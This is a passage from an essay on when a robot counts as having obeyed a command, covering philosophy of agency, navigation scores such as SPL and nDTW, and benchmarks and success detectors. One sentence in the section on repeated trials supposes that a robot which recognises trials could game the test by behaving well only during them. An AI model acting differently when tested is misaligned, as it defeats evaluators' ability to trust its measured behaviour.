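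The negative condition gives the wrong answer when a backup would have produced the same result. For example, the floor might be a conveyor set to carry the robot to the chair by noon if the robot stops for any reason. The robot drives there by itself, and the conveyor never starts. The robot plainly did what it was told, but by the definition it did not see to it that it was at the chair, because it would have been there at noon anyway. Changing Q to "the robot has driven itself to the chair" fixes this, but only by putting the process into the description of the result.

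A helpful person poses less of a problem for this view than a conveyor does. Belnap reports that Ingmar Pörn, in 1977, considered requiring that the result would not have occurred without the agent's action, but rejected this for the weaker requirement that the result not be independent of the action. If a robot drove itself, but someone on the sofa would probably have pushed it had it stalled, the robot gets credit only under the weaker requirement.

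It also matters what the agent is supposed to see to. Fox (2014), in *The Semantics of Imperatives*, asks whether a person told "If you see John, say hello!" could satisfy the command by avoiding John. Because of the command, that person would see to it that the conditional statement "if you see John, you say hello" is true. Fox calls this a perverse way of satisfying the command. It is better described as "avoided", Vranas's label for conditional commands whose condition never comes about.

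### Asking for a push

Suppose the robot in execution 6 breaks down and says "Please push me to the chair", and the person does. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, built a logic for such cases on Hamblin's ideas. They distinguish responsibility for achieving a state of affairs from responsibility for performing an action, and they allow an agent to discharge either through somebody else. If SₓA means that agent x is responsible for achieving A, one of their axioms is:

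SₓSᵧA → SₓA

Chellas proposed the axiom that if x is responsible for y's being responsible for A, then x is responsible for A. He took it from the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. By this axiom, the robot that got itself pushed to the chair may have brought itself there.

Belnap's logic supports the opposite conclusion. It assumes that any choice by one agent is compatible with any choice by another, so the person could have refused the robot's request. Norman and Reed note that, under this assumption, one agent can never see to it that a different agent sees to something.

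Ordinary commands vary in how much delegation they allow. An assistant told to get a letter to the post office can send a courier, but someone told to take more exercise can't have another person do it. "Go to the chair" seems closer to the first command. Asking for a push is a way for a robot to get to the chair, much as taking a lift is a way for it to get upstairs. In execution 6 as described, however, the robot asked for nothing, so it gets no credit for the push even under the legal maxim.

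### Commands as sets of acts

Logicians can also build the connection to the agent into the meaning of the command. *Compliance and Command I* (Fine, 2018) takes that meaning to be the actions that comply with the command and those that contravene it. Chellas had worked with possible worlds. Krister Segerberg drew on the logic of computer programs, in which an action is a transition from one state to another. If a transition consists only of the states before and after, the robot that drove from the door to the chair made the same transition as the robot that somebody pushed there.

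On Fine's account, we have to ask whether the robot performed an act of going to the chair. It did not in execution 6 or 7. In execution 6, it drove only to the middle of the room, and in execution 7, it did nothing.

Fine also requires compliance to be exact, meaning that no part of the act is irrelevant to the command. In *Compliance and Conjunction*, Elgin gives the example of someone who shuts a door and opens a window. The whole act doesn't comply with "Shut the door", but the shutting of the door does.

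Exactness helps to solve a problem that the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross raised. Whenever a robot satisfies "Go to the chair", it also does one of the two things in "Go to the chair or knock over the lamp". If logic looked only at what satisfies a command, the second command would follow from the first, but a robot told to go to the chair may not conclude that it has been told to do either. For Fine, command A entails command B only if:

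- every act that complies with A contains an act that complies with B, and
- every act that complies with B is part of some act that complies with A.

Knocking over the lamp complies with the second command, but it is not part of any act that exactly complies with "Go to the chair". The second condition is not met, so the inference fails.

Elgin argues that requiring exact compliance is still too strict. Jill tells Jack to fill one beaker with a red liquid and one with a blue liquid. Jack has a jug of blue, and a button that fills one beaker with red and half fills the other with blue. He presses the button and tops up the second beaker from the jug, so he has done what Jill said. But under Fine's rule for "and", his act must combine an act that exactly complies with the red half of the command and one that exactly complies with the blue half. Pressing the button does more than the red half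 requires, and pouring from the jug only finishes the blue half. Even "Fill a beaker with Red" is a problem, because no part of pressing the button produces the red liquid without the blue.

Execution 3 is similar if the lamp stood in the robot's path. A single drive took the robot to the chair and knocked the lamp over, and it may be impossible to separate out a part of the drive that only took the robot to the chair. If so, an exact account would deny that the robot complied. Elgin's example suggests that this is a mistake, and that the robot went to the chair as told and also did some damage.

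Elgin credits Jack because his acts directly caused the beakers to be full, so that result "was no accident". That standard also excludes the pushed robot. But an agent's acts can cause a result by accident.

### The right result by accident

Donald Davidson described the classic case in his essay "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows he could achieve this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his hands shake and he loses hold of the rope. His desire and his belief caused what he wanted, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

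In a robot version of the case, the robot is standing on a sloping floor when it hears "Go to the chair" and starts to compute a route. The computation overheats a circuit, which releases the brakes, and the robot rolls downhill and stops beside the chair. The command caused the robot to adopt the goal, and adopting the goal caused it to arrive. Without the command, it would not have moved. But the robot never carried out the command, because it arrived before it had begun to drive.

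The chain can also go wrong after the agent has acted. In another of Davidson's examples, which he credits to Daniel Bennett, a man tries to shoot someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. Similarly, a robot might set off correctly towards the chair, hit a wet patch, spin out of control and stop in the right place.

These cases show that it isn't enough for the command to cause the result. The usual remedy is to add that it must do so in the right way, but like Searle's "special way", this explains little. A more useful suggestion is that the robots in both accidents lacked control. The Robotic Aid kept recomputing the nearest point of its target region as it drove, so it would have corrected a drift to the left. The rolling robot could not correct its course, so if the floor had sloped towards the desk, it would have ended up there.

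Control comes in degrees, so some cases remain unclear. A robot that skids for the last ten centimetres has surely gone to the chair, while one that skids for four metres has reached it mostly by luck.

### Robots without intentions and speakers who don't care

On Searle's standard, obeying an order requires treating it as a reason. Whether a program can have reasons or intentions is disputed, and anyone who thinks it can't must conclude that no robot has ever obeyed an order. It would be odd to say that a robot has never obeyed an order if it reliably goes wherever people send it.

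"Sees to it that" does not refer to intentions, but it requires the agent to make choices. Belnap recalls asking a computer scientist, after a lecture on parallel processing, whether "actor" and "agent" were more than an idle metaphor, and the scientist was aghast that Belnap needed to ask. Belnap listed running a program among the things that an agent can see to. On this reading, the person on the sofa sees to it that the robot goes to the chair, and the robot is only the means.

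A robot whose program determines every movement also has only one possible future at each moment, unless chance or another agent intervenes, so it never has a choice in Belnap's sense. An engineer can avoid this conclusion by counting the options that the program compares, such as driving on or stopping, as the robot's choices. The verdict then depends on how the engineer describes the program. A different description would be unlikely to change the verdict on execution 6, because a robot with a dead motor has no options under any description.

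Suppes and Crangle, who taught their robot to stop at the right place in front of a door, wrote that philosophers and computer scientists had overemphasised the question of whether computers have genuine intentionality. They did not deny its central importance, but they considered the ability to learn a stronger test of intelligence in many ways. Because that remark is about intelligence, it doesn't show that a robot can obey without intentions. Their complaint about method is more relevant here. A proposed foundation for mathematics has to reproduce arithmetic and analysis in detail, but a theory of intentionality faces no comparable demand, and people who have to judge robots now can't wait for the theory to improve.

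The other main objection is that the speaker may care only about the result. If the robot is carrying a drink and the person by the window only wants the drink, a push in the second half of the trip makes no difference, and it would be pedantic to insist that the robot had not satisfied the command.

This objection confuses what the speaker wants with what the speaker told the robot to do. If you get up to shut a door as ordered and the wind slams it first, the speaker has a shut door and the order no longer has a purpose, but you have neither carried it out nor failed to.

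English does not always distinguish commanding an action from commanding a result. Fox notes that "Shut the door!" can express the command that someone shut the door or that the door be shut, but says that one would normally expect the addressee to comply by performing an action with that result. A speaker who cares only about the result could say "I want the robot by the chair at noon" and leave open who moves it. Speaking to the robot suggests that the robot is supposed to do the work, though this is weak evidence if the robot is the only one listening. The fourth view is most convincing when the speaker intends to rely on the robot again, since a robot that needed a push once may need one again.

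### Moving the chair ten times

A tester can check for control without knowing whether a robot has intentions, by changing what the robot ought to respond to and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Crangle and colleagues wanted something similar from teaching. They wrote that an operator has to teach a robot a specific action but really wants it "to take whatever specific action is appropriate in the context".

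In a hypothetical test, two robots start at the middle of the south wall of a new room, six metres square, with a single chair. Each is told "Go to the chair", and achieves the result if it stops within one metre of the chair. The tracking robot finds the chair with its camera and stops half a metre away. The northbound robot responds to any command by driving three metres north. In the first trial, the chair is 3.5 metres north of the start, so both robots stop half a metre from it, and nobody watching could tell them apart. The tester then moves the chair before each new trial and repeats the command.

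| Trial | Position of the chair from the start | Northbound robot's distance from the chair | Northbound robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 m north | 0.5 m | Passes |
| 2 | 3 m north, 2 m east | 2.0 m | Fails |
| 3 | 5 m north, 1 m west | 2.2 m | Fails |
| 4 | 1 m north, 2 m east | 2.8 m | Fails |
| 5 | 2 m north, 2 m west | 2.2 m | Fails |
| 6 | 3.5 m north, 0.5 m east | 0.7 m | Passes |
| 7 | 5 m north, 2 m west | 2.8 m | Fails |
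| 8 | 5 m north, 1 m east | 2.2 m | Fails |
| 9 | 5 m north | 2.0 m | Fails |
| 10 | 4 m north, 2 m west | 2.2 m | Fails |

The tracking robot passes all ten trials and the northbound robot passes two. Each trial checks only the result, but the ten together provide evidence about the process that no single trial does.

If the tester places the chair at random, we can calculate how often the robot will pass by luck. The northbound robot passes when the chair is within a metre of its stopping point. That circle covers about 3.14 of the room's 36 square metres, so the robot passes about 8.7 per cent of the time. It will pass at least one of ten random trials in about 60 per cent of cases, but it will pass three in a row only about once in 1,500 attempts. A few random positions are therefore enough to detect a robot this crude. More trials help detect subtler faults, such as a camera that misses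 chairs on the left.

So far the test shows only that the robot goes wherever the chair is. A robot that drives to the nearest chair whenever it hears a voice would pass all ten trials. The tester should therefore vary the command too, sometimes saying "Go to the door" and sometimes saying nothing. A robot that is carrying out commands will go to the door when told to and stay put when told nothing. The vacuuming robot will fail because it leaves at noon whatever anyone says. Varying the command lets the tester check Searle's requirement that the agent act because of the order, without having to say what a reason is.

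The robot on the sloping floor will fail as soon as the chair is no longer downhill. But suppose that overheating always made it roll to wherever the chair was, and only when somebody had told it to go there. It would then pass every trial, and it would be strange to call its arrivals accidents rather than the result of an unusual way of driving.

A robot can also fail the test even if its earlier successes were not luck. The Robotic Aid has a fixed map, so if the tester moved a desk, the Aid would drive to the old place. It had succeeded earlier because whoever drew the map had recorded where the desk stood. In a fair test of the Aid, the tester would update the map whenever the desk moved.

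A more basic limitation is that the test measures what a robot tends to do. A tracking robot that passes all ten trials can still break down on the eleventh trip and need a push, and the northbound robot did drive to the chair in trial 1. A result check on one run shows that the robot arrived, and the ten trials indicate how likely it was to arrive under its own control, but neither records what moved the robot on a particular trip. To rule out a push in execution 6, somebody must have watched the run or logged the motor. The trials also assume that the robot treats them like any other command. A robot that recognised them could game the test by behaving well only during trials.

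### The eight executions on this view

The table keeps the one-metre limit, and assumes that the robot set off because of the command and was in control while it drove.

| Execution | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drives straight to the chair | Satisfied | Its own driving took it there |
| 2. Takes a long detour | Satisfied | Its own driving took it there |
| 3. Knocks over the lamp | Satisfied | Its own driving took it there, and the lamp is a side effect |
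| 4. Touches the chair and drives on | Not satisfied | It acted on the command but did not stay |
| 5. Stops 2.5 m short | Not satisfied | It acted on the command but did not get there |
| 6. Breaks down and a person pushes it | Not satisfied | Somebody else completed the trip |
| 7. Stays put while someone brings the chair | Not satisfied | Somebody else produced the result |
| 8. Goes to the chair at the desk | Not satisfied | It acted on the command but chose the wrong chair |

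A person can hold this view and also accept unspoken conditions, and would then judge execution 3 less favorably. On Hamblin's wholehearted standard, the robot in execution 6 deserves some credit for pursuing the command until its motor failed, whereas the robot in execution 7 never pursued it.

The verdict on execution 1 depends heavily on why we assume the robot set off. If this robot drives to the window whenever anyone speaks, it has not carried out the command, even though "drives straight to the chair and stops beside it" still describes the run correctly and a ceiling camera would record the same trip as if it had.

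## How far verdicts differ when robots are graded by end point and by route

A ceiling camera records where a robot stopped and how it got there, but not why it set off. Researchers who test robots on written directions have graded such recordings both by end point and by route, often for the same runs, so we can check how much the choice of test affects the verdict.

*Walk the Talk* (MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers, 2006) studied how programs can connect language, knowledge and action to follow route instructions in a simulated environment. In 2018, the Room-to-Room benchmark (R2R) moved the task into photographed buildings. Its designers sampled a start and a goal, took the shortest path between them and collected three written instructions for each path, averaging 29 words. *Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2019) concerns instructions such as "Turn left, walk up the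 stairs. Enter the bathroom."

An instruction like this describes a whole route, but Room-to-Room's three-metre rule depended only on where the robot stopped. Jain and colleagues objected that the benchmark barely measured whether a robot had followed the instruction. The reference path, the route the instruction describes, was always the shortest path to the goal, so a robot that ignored most of the instruction and headed straight for the goal would often take the right route anyway.

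### Three robots and a table

An invented example shows how the scores can differ. Eight marks on the floor, numbered 0 to 7, form a ring around a large table. Neighbouring marks are 3 metres apart, and a robot can move only around the ring. The robot starts at mark 0, a chair is at mark 2, and somebody says "Go to the chair the long way round". The reference path is 0, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 (18 metres), and the short way is 0, 1, 2 (6 metres).

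Three robots receive this instruction. The shortcut robot takes the short way and the obedient robot takes the long way, and both stop at the chair. The unfinished robot sets off the long way but stops at mark 4, 6 metres from the chair. A result check with the usual three-metre limit passes the shortcut and obedient robots and fails the unfinished one.

Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended success weighted by path length (SPL) as the main measure for navigation. Let S be 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails, L the length of its path, and L_min the length of the shortest path to the goal. The score for one run is:

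SPL = S × L_min / max(L, L_min)

Under SPL, the shortcut robot scores 6/6 = 1, the obedient robot 6/18 = 0.33 and the unfinished robot 0. SPL is already a process check because it depends on the trajectory's length, but it ignores where the trajectory went. Average SPL also doesn't distinguish failed runs from inefficient routes. A robot that succeeds in half its runs, always by the shortest path, averages 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary.

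Jain and colleagues proposed coverage weighted by length score (CLS) instead. The first part, path coverage, measures how close the robot came to each point of the reference path. If the reference path has n points, d(x) is the distance from point x to the nearest point the robot visited, and r is the success limit, then:

PC = (1/n) × the sum, over all points x on the reference path, of exp(−d(x)/r)

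The second part checks whether the robot travelled a sensible distance for the amount of the path it covered. If L_ref is the length of the reference path:

E = PC × L_ref

LS = E / (E + |E − L|)

CLS = PC × LS

For the shortcut robot, the seven values of d(x) are 0, 3, 6, 9, 6, 3 and 0 metres, which gives a coverage of 0.437. The expected length E is 7.86 metres and the robot drove 6 metres, so LS is 0.809 and CLS is 0.35.

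The third score comes from Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*. Dynamic time warping, which engineers have long used in speech processing, pairs the points of two paths in order. Every point must belong to at least one pair, and the pairing may never go backwards along either path. DTW is the smallest total distance that such a pairing can achieve, and the normalized version (nDTW) turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

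nDTW = exp(−DTW / (n × r))

For the shortcut robot, one optimal pairing matches reference marks 0 and 7 with the robot's mark 0, mark 6 with mark 1, and marks 5, 4, 3 and 2 with mark 2. The distances are 0, 3, 9, 9, 6, 3 and 0 metres, which total 30 metres, so nDTW is exp(−30/21) = 0.24. Ilharco and colleagues also defined SDTW, which equals nDTW for successful runs and 0 for failed ones.

| Robot | Stops within 3 m | SPL | CLS | nDTW | SDTW |
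|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Yes | 1 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Obedient | Yes | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unfinished | No | 0 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0 |

SPL ranks the shortcut robot first, although it did the opposite of what the speaker said. CLS and nDTW rank it last, below a robot that never reached the chair. With a pass mark of 0.5 for nDTW, the result check and the route check would give opposite verdicts on two of the three robots. SDTW is the only score in the table that ranks the robot that followed the command first and also fails the robot that didn't arrive.

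CLS has a gap of its own, because coverage doesn't depend on order. Suppose the command is again "Visit the desk only after the shelf", and the door, the shelf and the desk are all 3 metres from one another. The robot should go from the door to the shelf, then to the desk, then back to the door. If it visits the desk first, its CLS is still 1, while its nDTW falls to 0.61. An nDTW pass mark of 0.5 would still accept this run, whereas a temporal-logic test would reject it. SPL can't distinguish the correct run from the wrong one, because the shortest path from the door to the door is 0 metres long and any robot that moves therefore scores 0.

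### Paying for the goal or for the route

Real robots may differ much less than invented ones, and on Room-to-Room they hardly differed. Jain and colleagues trained the same navigation program with two reward functions. One rewarded the robot for getting closer to the goal and for stopping near it. The other gave a reward only at the end of the run, equal to the run's CLS, plus 1 if the robot succeeded. In buildings that neither robot had seen, the goal-rewarded robot succeeded in 41.1 per cent of runs and had a CLS of 47.4 per cent, while the route-rewarded robot succeeded in 40.8 per cent and had a CLS of 50.9 per cent.

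They then built a harder benchmark, Room-for-Room (R4R), by joining pairs of Room-to-Room paths, along with their instructions, wherever one path ended near the start of another. In unseen buildings, the reference path in R4R averages 20.2 metres and the shortest path to the goal averages 10.1, so going straight to the goal is no longer the same as following the instructions. The table gives their results on R4R and those of a rerun by Ilharco and colleagues, all in per cent. The random robot picks among neighbouring positions at random at each step.

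| Study | Robot | Success rate | SPL | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Goal-rewarded | 28.6 | 10.2 | 20.4 |
| Jain and colleagues | Route-rewarded | 26.1 | 7.7 | 34.6 |
| Jain and colleagues | Random | 13.8 | 2.2 | 22.3 |
| Ilharco and colleagues | Goal-rewarded | 28.7 | 15.0 | 33.4 |
| Ilharco and colleagues | Route-rewarded | 28.5 | 21.4 | 35.4 |
| Ilharco and colleagues | Random | 13.7 | 2.2 | 22.3 |

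In the first study, the goal-rewarded robot scores higher on success and SPL, but the route-rewarded robot scores 14 points higher on CLS.

That gap probably overstates how much better the route-rewarded robot followed instructions. The random robot, which had no instructions, got a higher CLS than the goal-rewarded robot. One likely reason is that CLS penalises extra length, and the goal-rewarded robot travelled 32.5 metres on average, about 12 more than the reference path. Part of its low score may therefore reflect wandering in search of the goal.

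Jain and colleagues obtained better evidence by cutting the instructions to their last five words or punctuation marks. The goal-rewarded robot's CLS stayed at 20.4 per cent, while the route-rewarded robot's fell from 34.6 to 25.3. The route-rewarded robot had evidently been using the rest of the instruction to choose its route. The missing words had also helped the goal-rewarded robot reach its goal, since its success rate fell from 28.6 to 23.4 per cent without them, but they made no difference to how well it kept to the path.

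The rerun makes the reversal look fragile. Ilharco and colleagues used their own implementation, rewarded gains in nDTW instead of CLS, and penalized the goal-rewarded robot for failing. The CLS gap shrank to 2 points, and the route-rewarded robot now led on SPL as well. It scored 30.4 per cent on nDTW, against 26.9 for the goal-rewarded robot. Ilharco and colleagues attributed the route-rewarded robot's SPL lead to path lengths that happened to be closer to those of the reference paths, not to better route-following. The SPL results in *BabyWalk* (2020), however, match the first study's. Its robot consistently beat earlier methods, but a goal-rewarded rival had better SPL on R4R and on two sets of still longer routes.

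I would therefore put little weight on the figure of 14 points.

Both studies agree that the two rewards produce robots with similar success rates but different routes, and that a success rate alone would not reveal the difference in routes.

### Which paths people preferred

Ilharco and colleagues also tested whether their score matches human judgement. They drew random maps with one blue path and five orange ones, and asked nine people to imagine that they had told a robot to take the blue path. The raters ranked the orange paths by how much they would prefer the robot to take each one. The study covered 505 sets of paths, or 2,525 pairs of a blue path and an orange one.

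For each set, the researchers checked which score's ranking correlated better with the human ranking. Leaving out ties, nDTW did better than the robot's final distance from the goal in 254 sets and worse in 9. It did better than CLS in 162 sets and worse in 46. SDTW did better than plain success in 219 sets and worse in 16, and better than SPL in 219 and worse in 17.

These lopsided results depend on the question. The raters imagined a speaker who had specified the whole path, so they unsurprisingly preferred robots that kept to it. Nobody asked them to imagine saying only "Go to the chair", and the maps contained no words, furniture or hazards. The study shows that nDTW is a good measure of closeness to a path when people want closeness, but it didn't test how often they do.

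### When the reference path is only one good route

Jain and colleagues treated the reference path as a "golden standard" and required that only an exact match with it receive a perfect score. But a reference path is often one of many good routes, so a robot graded by route can lose points for taking another that is as good or better.

Route scores can penalise a robot that did nothing wrong. In the ring example, if the chair is moved to mark 4, directly opposite the robot, and the command is shortened to "Go to the chair", both ways round are 12 metres long and either satisfies the command. If the reference path happens to be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and the robot goes 0, 7, 6, 5, 4, its SPL is 1, but its CLS is 0.33 and its nDTW is 0.20. Both route scores are lower than those of the shortcut robot, which disobeyed an explicit instruction.

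The reply is strongest for commands that name only a destination. *VLN-Trans* (2023) describes a test of this kind built from Room-to-Room, called R2R-Last, which keeps only the last sentence of each instruction to describe where the robot should end up. Grading R2R-Last by the original path would require a robot to follow directions it never received. The reply also applies, though less strongly, to a command such as "Go to the chair past the window", which specifies one point on the way and leaves the rest of the route open.

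Grading by end point alone works poorly when the instructions describe the route turn by turn. *PRET* (2024) notes that RxR, a multilingual successor to Room-to-Room, has longer paths that are not the shortest possible, and longer, more detailed instructions. A robot that finds a quicker way in RxR has usually skipped part of what it was told to do. The speaker may also have a reason for the detour that the robot can't see. Jain and colleagues mention search-and-rescue teams, where the direct path could take a rolling robot into an area more likely to collapse.

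Even detailed directions don't specify where in the corridor to drive, but nDTW penalizes small offsets only slightly. A robot that stayed half a metre to one side of every reference point would score about exp(−0.5/3) = 0.85.

SPL has a similar weakness, since it treats the shortest path as the best. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the shortest path may be slower or waste energy, depending on how the robot moves, and that SPL favours tight turns around obstacles while ignoring pauses and turning on the spot. A robot searching for an object also can't know the shortest path, because it doesn't know where the object is. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), GPT-6 Astra found the named object in 28 of 50 runs on one set of buildings, with an SPL of 22 per cent, so its successful runs averaged about 40 per cent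 of the maximum score. They lost the rest partly through poor searching and partly because the model didn't know where to look.

A tester could reduce the problem by listing several acceptable paths and scoring the robot against the closest one, much as BEHAVIOR's score does for arrangements of apples and jars. If the list included both ways round the table, a robot that took either would score 1. But the list grows quickly in a building with many rooms. For "Go to the chair", it would have to include nearly every path that ends at the chair, so the route score would become a complicated way of checking whether the robot got there.

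### Navigation scores in 2026

Most of the field still counts success by end point. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) defines success as a final state within a set distance of the target. Some systems also learn from the end point. In *GlanceNav* (2026), Dao, Pham and colleagues first trained their robot on expert runs, then rewarded it only for stopping within the success limit, by an amount that depended on its final distance from the goal. The robot succeeded in 71.9 per cent of runs on a free-movement version of Room-to-Room and 73.6 per cent on the matching version of RxR. *Robostral Navigate* (2026) reports 77.4 and 75.1 per cent, with SPL (success weighted by path length) of 74.2 and 68.7.

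General-purpose models have scored higher, but on smaller samples. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the model succeeded in 88 of 100 Room-to-Room runs and 90 of 100 RxR runs, and its route score (nDTW) on RxR was 83 per cent. So a robot can now do well on both end point and route at once, though these results all come from simulated buildings. When Wang, Sheng and colleagues tested existing methods on a physical robot, one method's success rate fell from 61 per cent in simulation to 22 per cent, while a method with separate planning and control succeeded in 51 per cent of physical runs.

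The two kinds of score still rank systems differently. A comparison in *GroundingVLN* (2026) includes two systems of about the same size, tested on the same RxR buildings. The first succeeded in 63.5 per cent of runs and scored 46.8 on nDTW, which measures how closely a robot keeps to the route. The second succeeded in 61.4 per cent and scored 70.0. Part of this 23-point gap may come from the first system's failed runs ending further from the goal, since nDTW also counts failed runs. The first system's average final distance from the goal was 5.71 metres, compared with 4.58 for the second.

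Success rates can also differ widely when average route scores are similar, so the route score alone is a poor guide to how often a robot reaches its goal. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the model succeeded in 39 of 50 Room-to-Room runs (78 per cent), with an nDTW of 72.2. In *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026), the same model in a different set-up succeeded in 26 of 50 (52 per cent), with an nDTW of 70.8. The runs were not matched, so these results are not a fair comparison of the two set-ups.

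### Whether the words chose the route

A robot can take the right route without using the command. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* that success is a measure of the whole system and doesn't show what the language contributed. The same is true of a high nDTW score, since a robot that always goes straight on at a junction will match the reference path whenever that path does.

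Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NavBind* using pairs of routes that share a stretch, reach a fork facing the same way and then part. They kept the half of the instruction that describes the journey so far and added an ending for one branch or the other. The robot's position, view and history stayed the same, so only the ending differed. They did this in 3,252 situations with four navigation systems and examined up to four actions after the fork.

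The table shows the systems' success rates on RxR alongside two of the results, all in per cent. The last column gives the share of situations in which each instruction made the actions for its own branch more likely. Random choice would give about 25%.

| System | Success rate | Same actions under both instructions | Each instruction favoured its own branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1 | 85.8 | 29.2 |
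| FutureNav | 54.5 | 25.5 | 70.6 |
| StreamVLN | 54.4 | 32.4 | 80.4 |
| JanusVLN | 51.4 | 30.8 | 72.9 |

Uni-NaVid has the highest success rate but barely responds to the instruction at a fork. On average, the matching instruction made the right actions only about 1.3 per cent more likely, compared with about 130 per cent for StreamVLN, whose success rate is less than two points lower.

The test covers only a few steps, and a robot that takes the wrong branch may notice later and turn back. Some of the recombined instructions may also be awkwardly worded. But these limitations are unlikely to account for such a large difference, and neither the end-point score nor the route score would have shown it. For the same reason, the pushed robot in execution 6 would get the same scores as the robot in execution 1 if it followed the same path.

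### Separate verdicts on the task and the service

A robot's service can be judged separately, just as its safety can. In *HODAgent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a control system for humanoid service robots and tested it in 164 simulated cases. In a typical case, the robot goes to two or three places in order while a simulated user asks questions. In 15 cases, the user also interrupts the robot on its way and later tells it to resume.

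A rule-based program decides whether the robot completed the task. A language model separately judges the service, including whether the robot's answers were relevant and true and whether it followed requests made during the task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues kept the two verdicts separate so that a good result on one couldn't hide a failure on the other. The table compares their system with ReAct, a simpler method that chooses each step from the current request, the current view and the last result. Both systems used the same language model, and the figures are percentages of cases.

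| System | Task completed | Service acceptable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 87.2 | 75.6 | 75.0 |
| HODAgent | 92.1 | 91.5 | 84.8 |

HODAgent leads by 5 points on task completion and by 16 on service. ReAct completed the task but failed on service in 20 cases, and provided good service without completing the task in only one. HODAgent's failures were more evenly split, with 12 of the first kind and 11 of the second.

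In *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 64 benchmarks and found that only 5 explicitly test whether an agent can anticipate the effects of its actions, and only 3 test whether it can verify the outcome. The others measure these abilities only indirectly, through task success.

*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) grades the process without a reference path. The benchmark has 35 simulated science experiments, such as measuring the strength of an acid with a robot arm and a pH meter. The agent gets a goal but no method. To succeed, it must give the correct answer, cite readings from an instrument it used in that run under the required conditions, and put the bench back in order. An agent that correctly guesses the acid's strength without measuring it therefore fails.

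The success rates are low. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of seven agents with 41.4 per cent, and four of the others stayed below 9. To see where the failures happened, Gao, Zheng and colleagues check each run against six milestones. For a measuring task these are:

1. The robot acts on the apparatus.
2. The apparatus is ready for a measurement.
3. The robot takes a first valid reading.
4. It has enough valid readings.
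5. Its answer is accurate and properly supported.
6. The bench is back in order.

The first four are minimal conditions that any valid method meets, so they don't penalize an agent for choosing an unexpected valid method, as CLS and nDTW can.

The milestones distinguish failures that the success rate counts as the same. In 49 to 56 per cent of the strongest agents' failed runs, the agent had gathered enough readings but then gave an inaccurate answer or left the experiment incomplete. Other agents mostly failed before that point, often because they couldn't handle the equipment. When the researchers had every operation in five of the tasks carried out for the agents, three agents' success rates rose from at most 20 per cent to at least 70 per cent. Giving these three agents the method instead did not help any of them.

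## Whether a result can be verified without looking at the process

The grader in a simulated laboratory can look up whether the bench is back in order, and most of the household and navigation tests described so far allow the same kind of check. With a real robot, no program stores the true distance between the robot and the chair, so somebody has to estimate it. In *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen and colleagues list unverifiable outcomes among five constraints that separate physical work from work on a computer. Judging robots by results alone therefore requires a reliable way to determine the result.

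### People, sensors and models

A person can check a robot's result by going over and looking at it. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robots and concludes that human verdicts come closest to the intended task but are costly to obtain. It also finds that, across the field, as verdicts become cheaper and more frequent, a high score is weaker evidence that the robot did the intended task.

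Real trials are expensive, so samples are small. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) reports that researchers typically compare robot programs on 20 to 30 real trials. If a program's true success rate is 50 per cent, its measured rate over 25 trials can easily be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent.

Sensors are cheaper, but they measure something narrower than the result. A laser rangefinder can detect that the robot is within a metre of an obstacle, but not whether the obstacle is the right chair. The Robotic Aid's map-based stopping test likewise could not detect whether the desk was still there. Wan and colleagues point out that a true-or-false test of the final state needs the exact position of each object, which is available in a simulator but can only be estimated from camera images.

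The usual substitute is a success detector built on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. An early example, *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023), classified an image or short clip as a success or not, then combined the answers for several clips into a verdict on the whole run.

Most detectors still receive pictures from the whole attempt, so strictly they check the process, even though they are used to judge the result. The pictures from the middle may often be unnecessary. In the tests by Navasardyan and colleagues, two of the fourteen sources supplied only pictures from the start and the end. The best detector scored 84 and 79 per cent on these, compared with an average of 77 per cent. This is only weak evidence, because the tasks differed between sources.

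### How often the detectors are right

A detector that labels every attempt a failure looks accurate if most attempts fail. One detector, RoboFAC-7B, has a published accuracy of 80.6 per cent, but 79.7 per cent of the attempts in its test set were failures. When Navasardyan and colleagues tested it on 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures.

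They therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a detector passes and the share of failures it rejects. Guessing scores 50 per cent. Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Detectors do very well on robots like those in their training data. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a detector on 52,598 records of robot attempts. On 268 new attempts by a familiar type of arm, it reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2 per cent and an AUROC of 0.993. On 459 attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, its AUROC was 0.890. The model Chen started from scored 0.900 on the same attempts, so the extra training did not help there.

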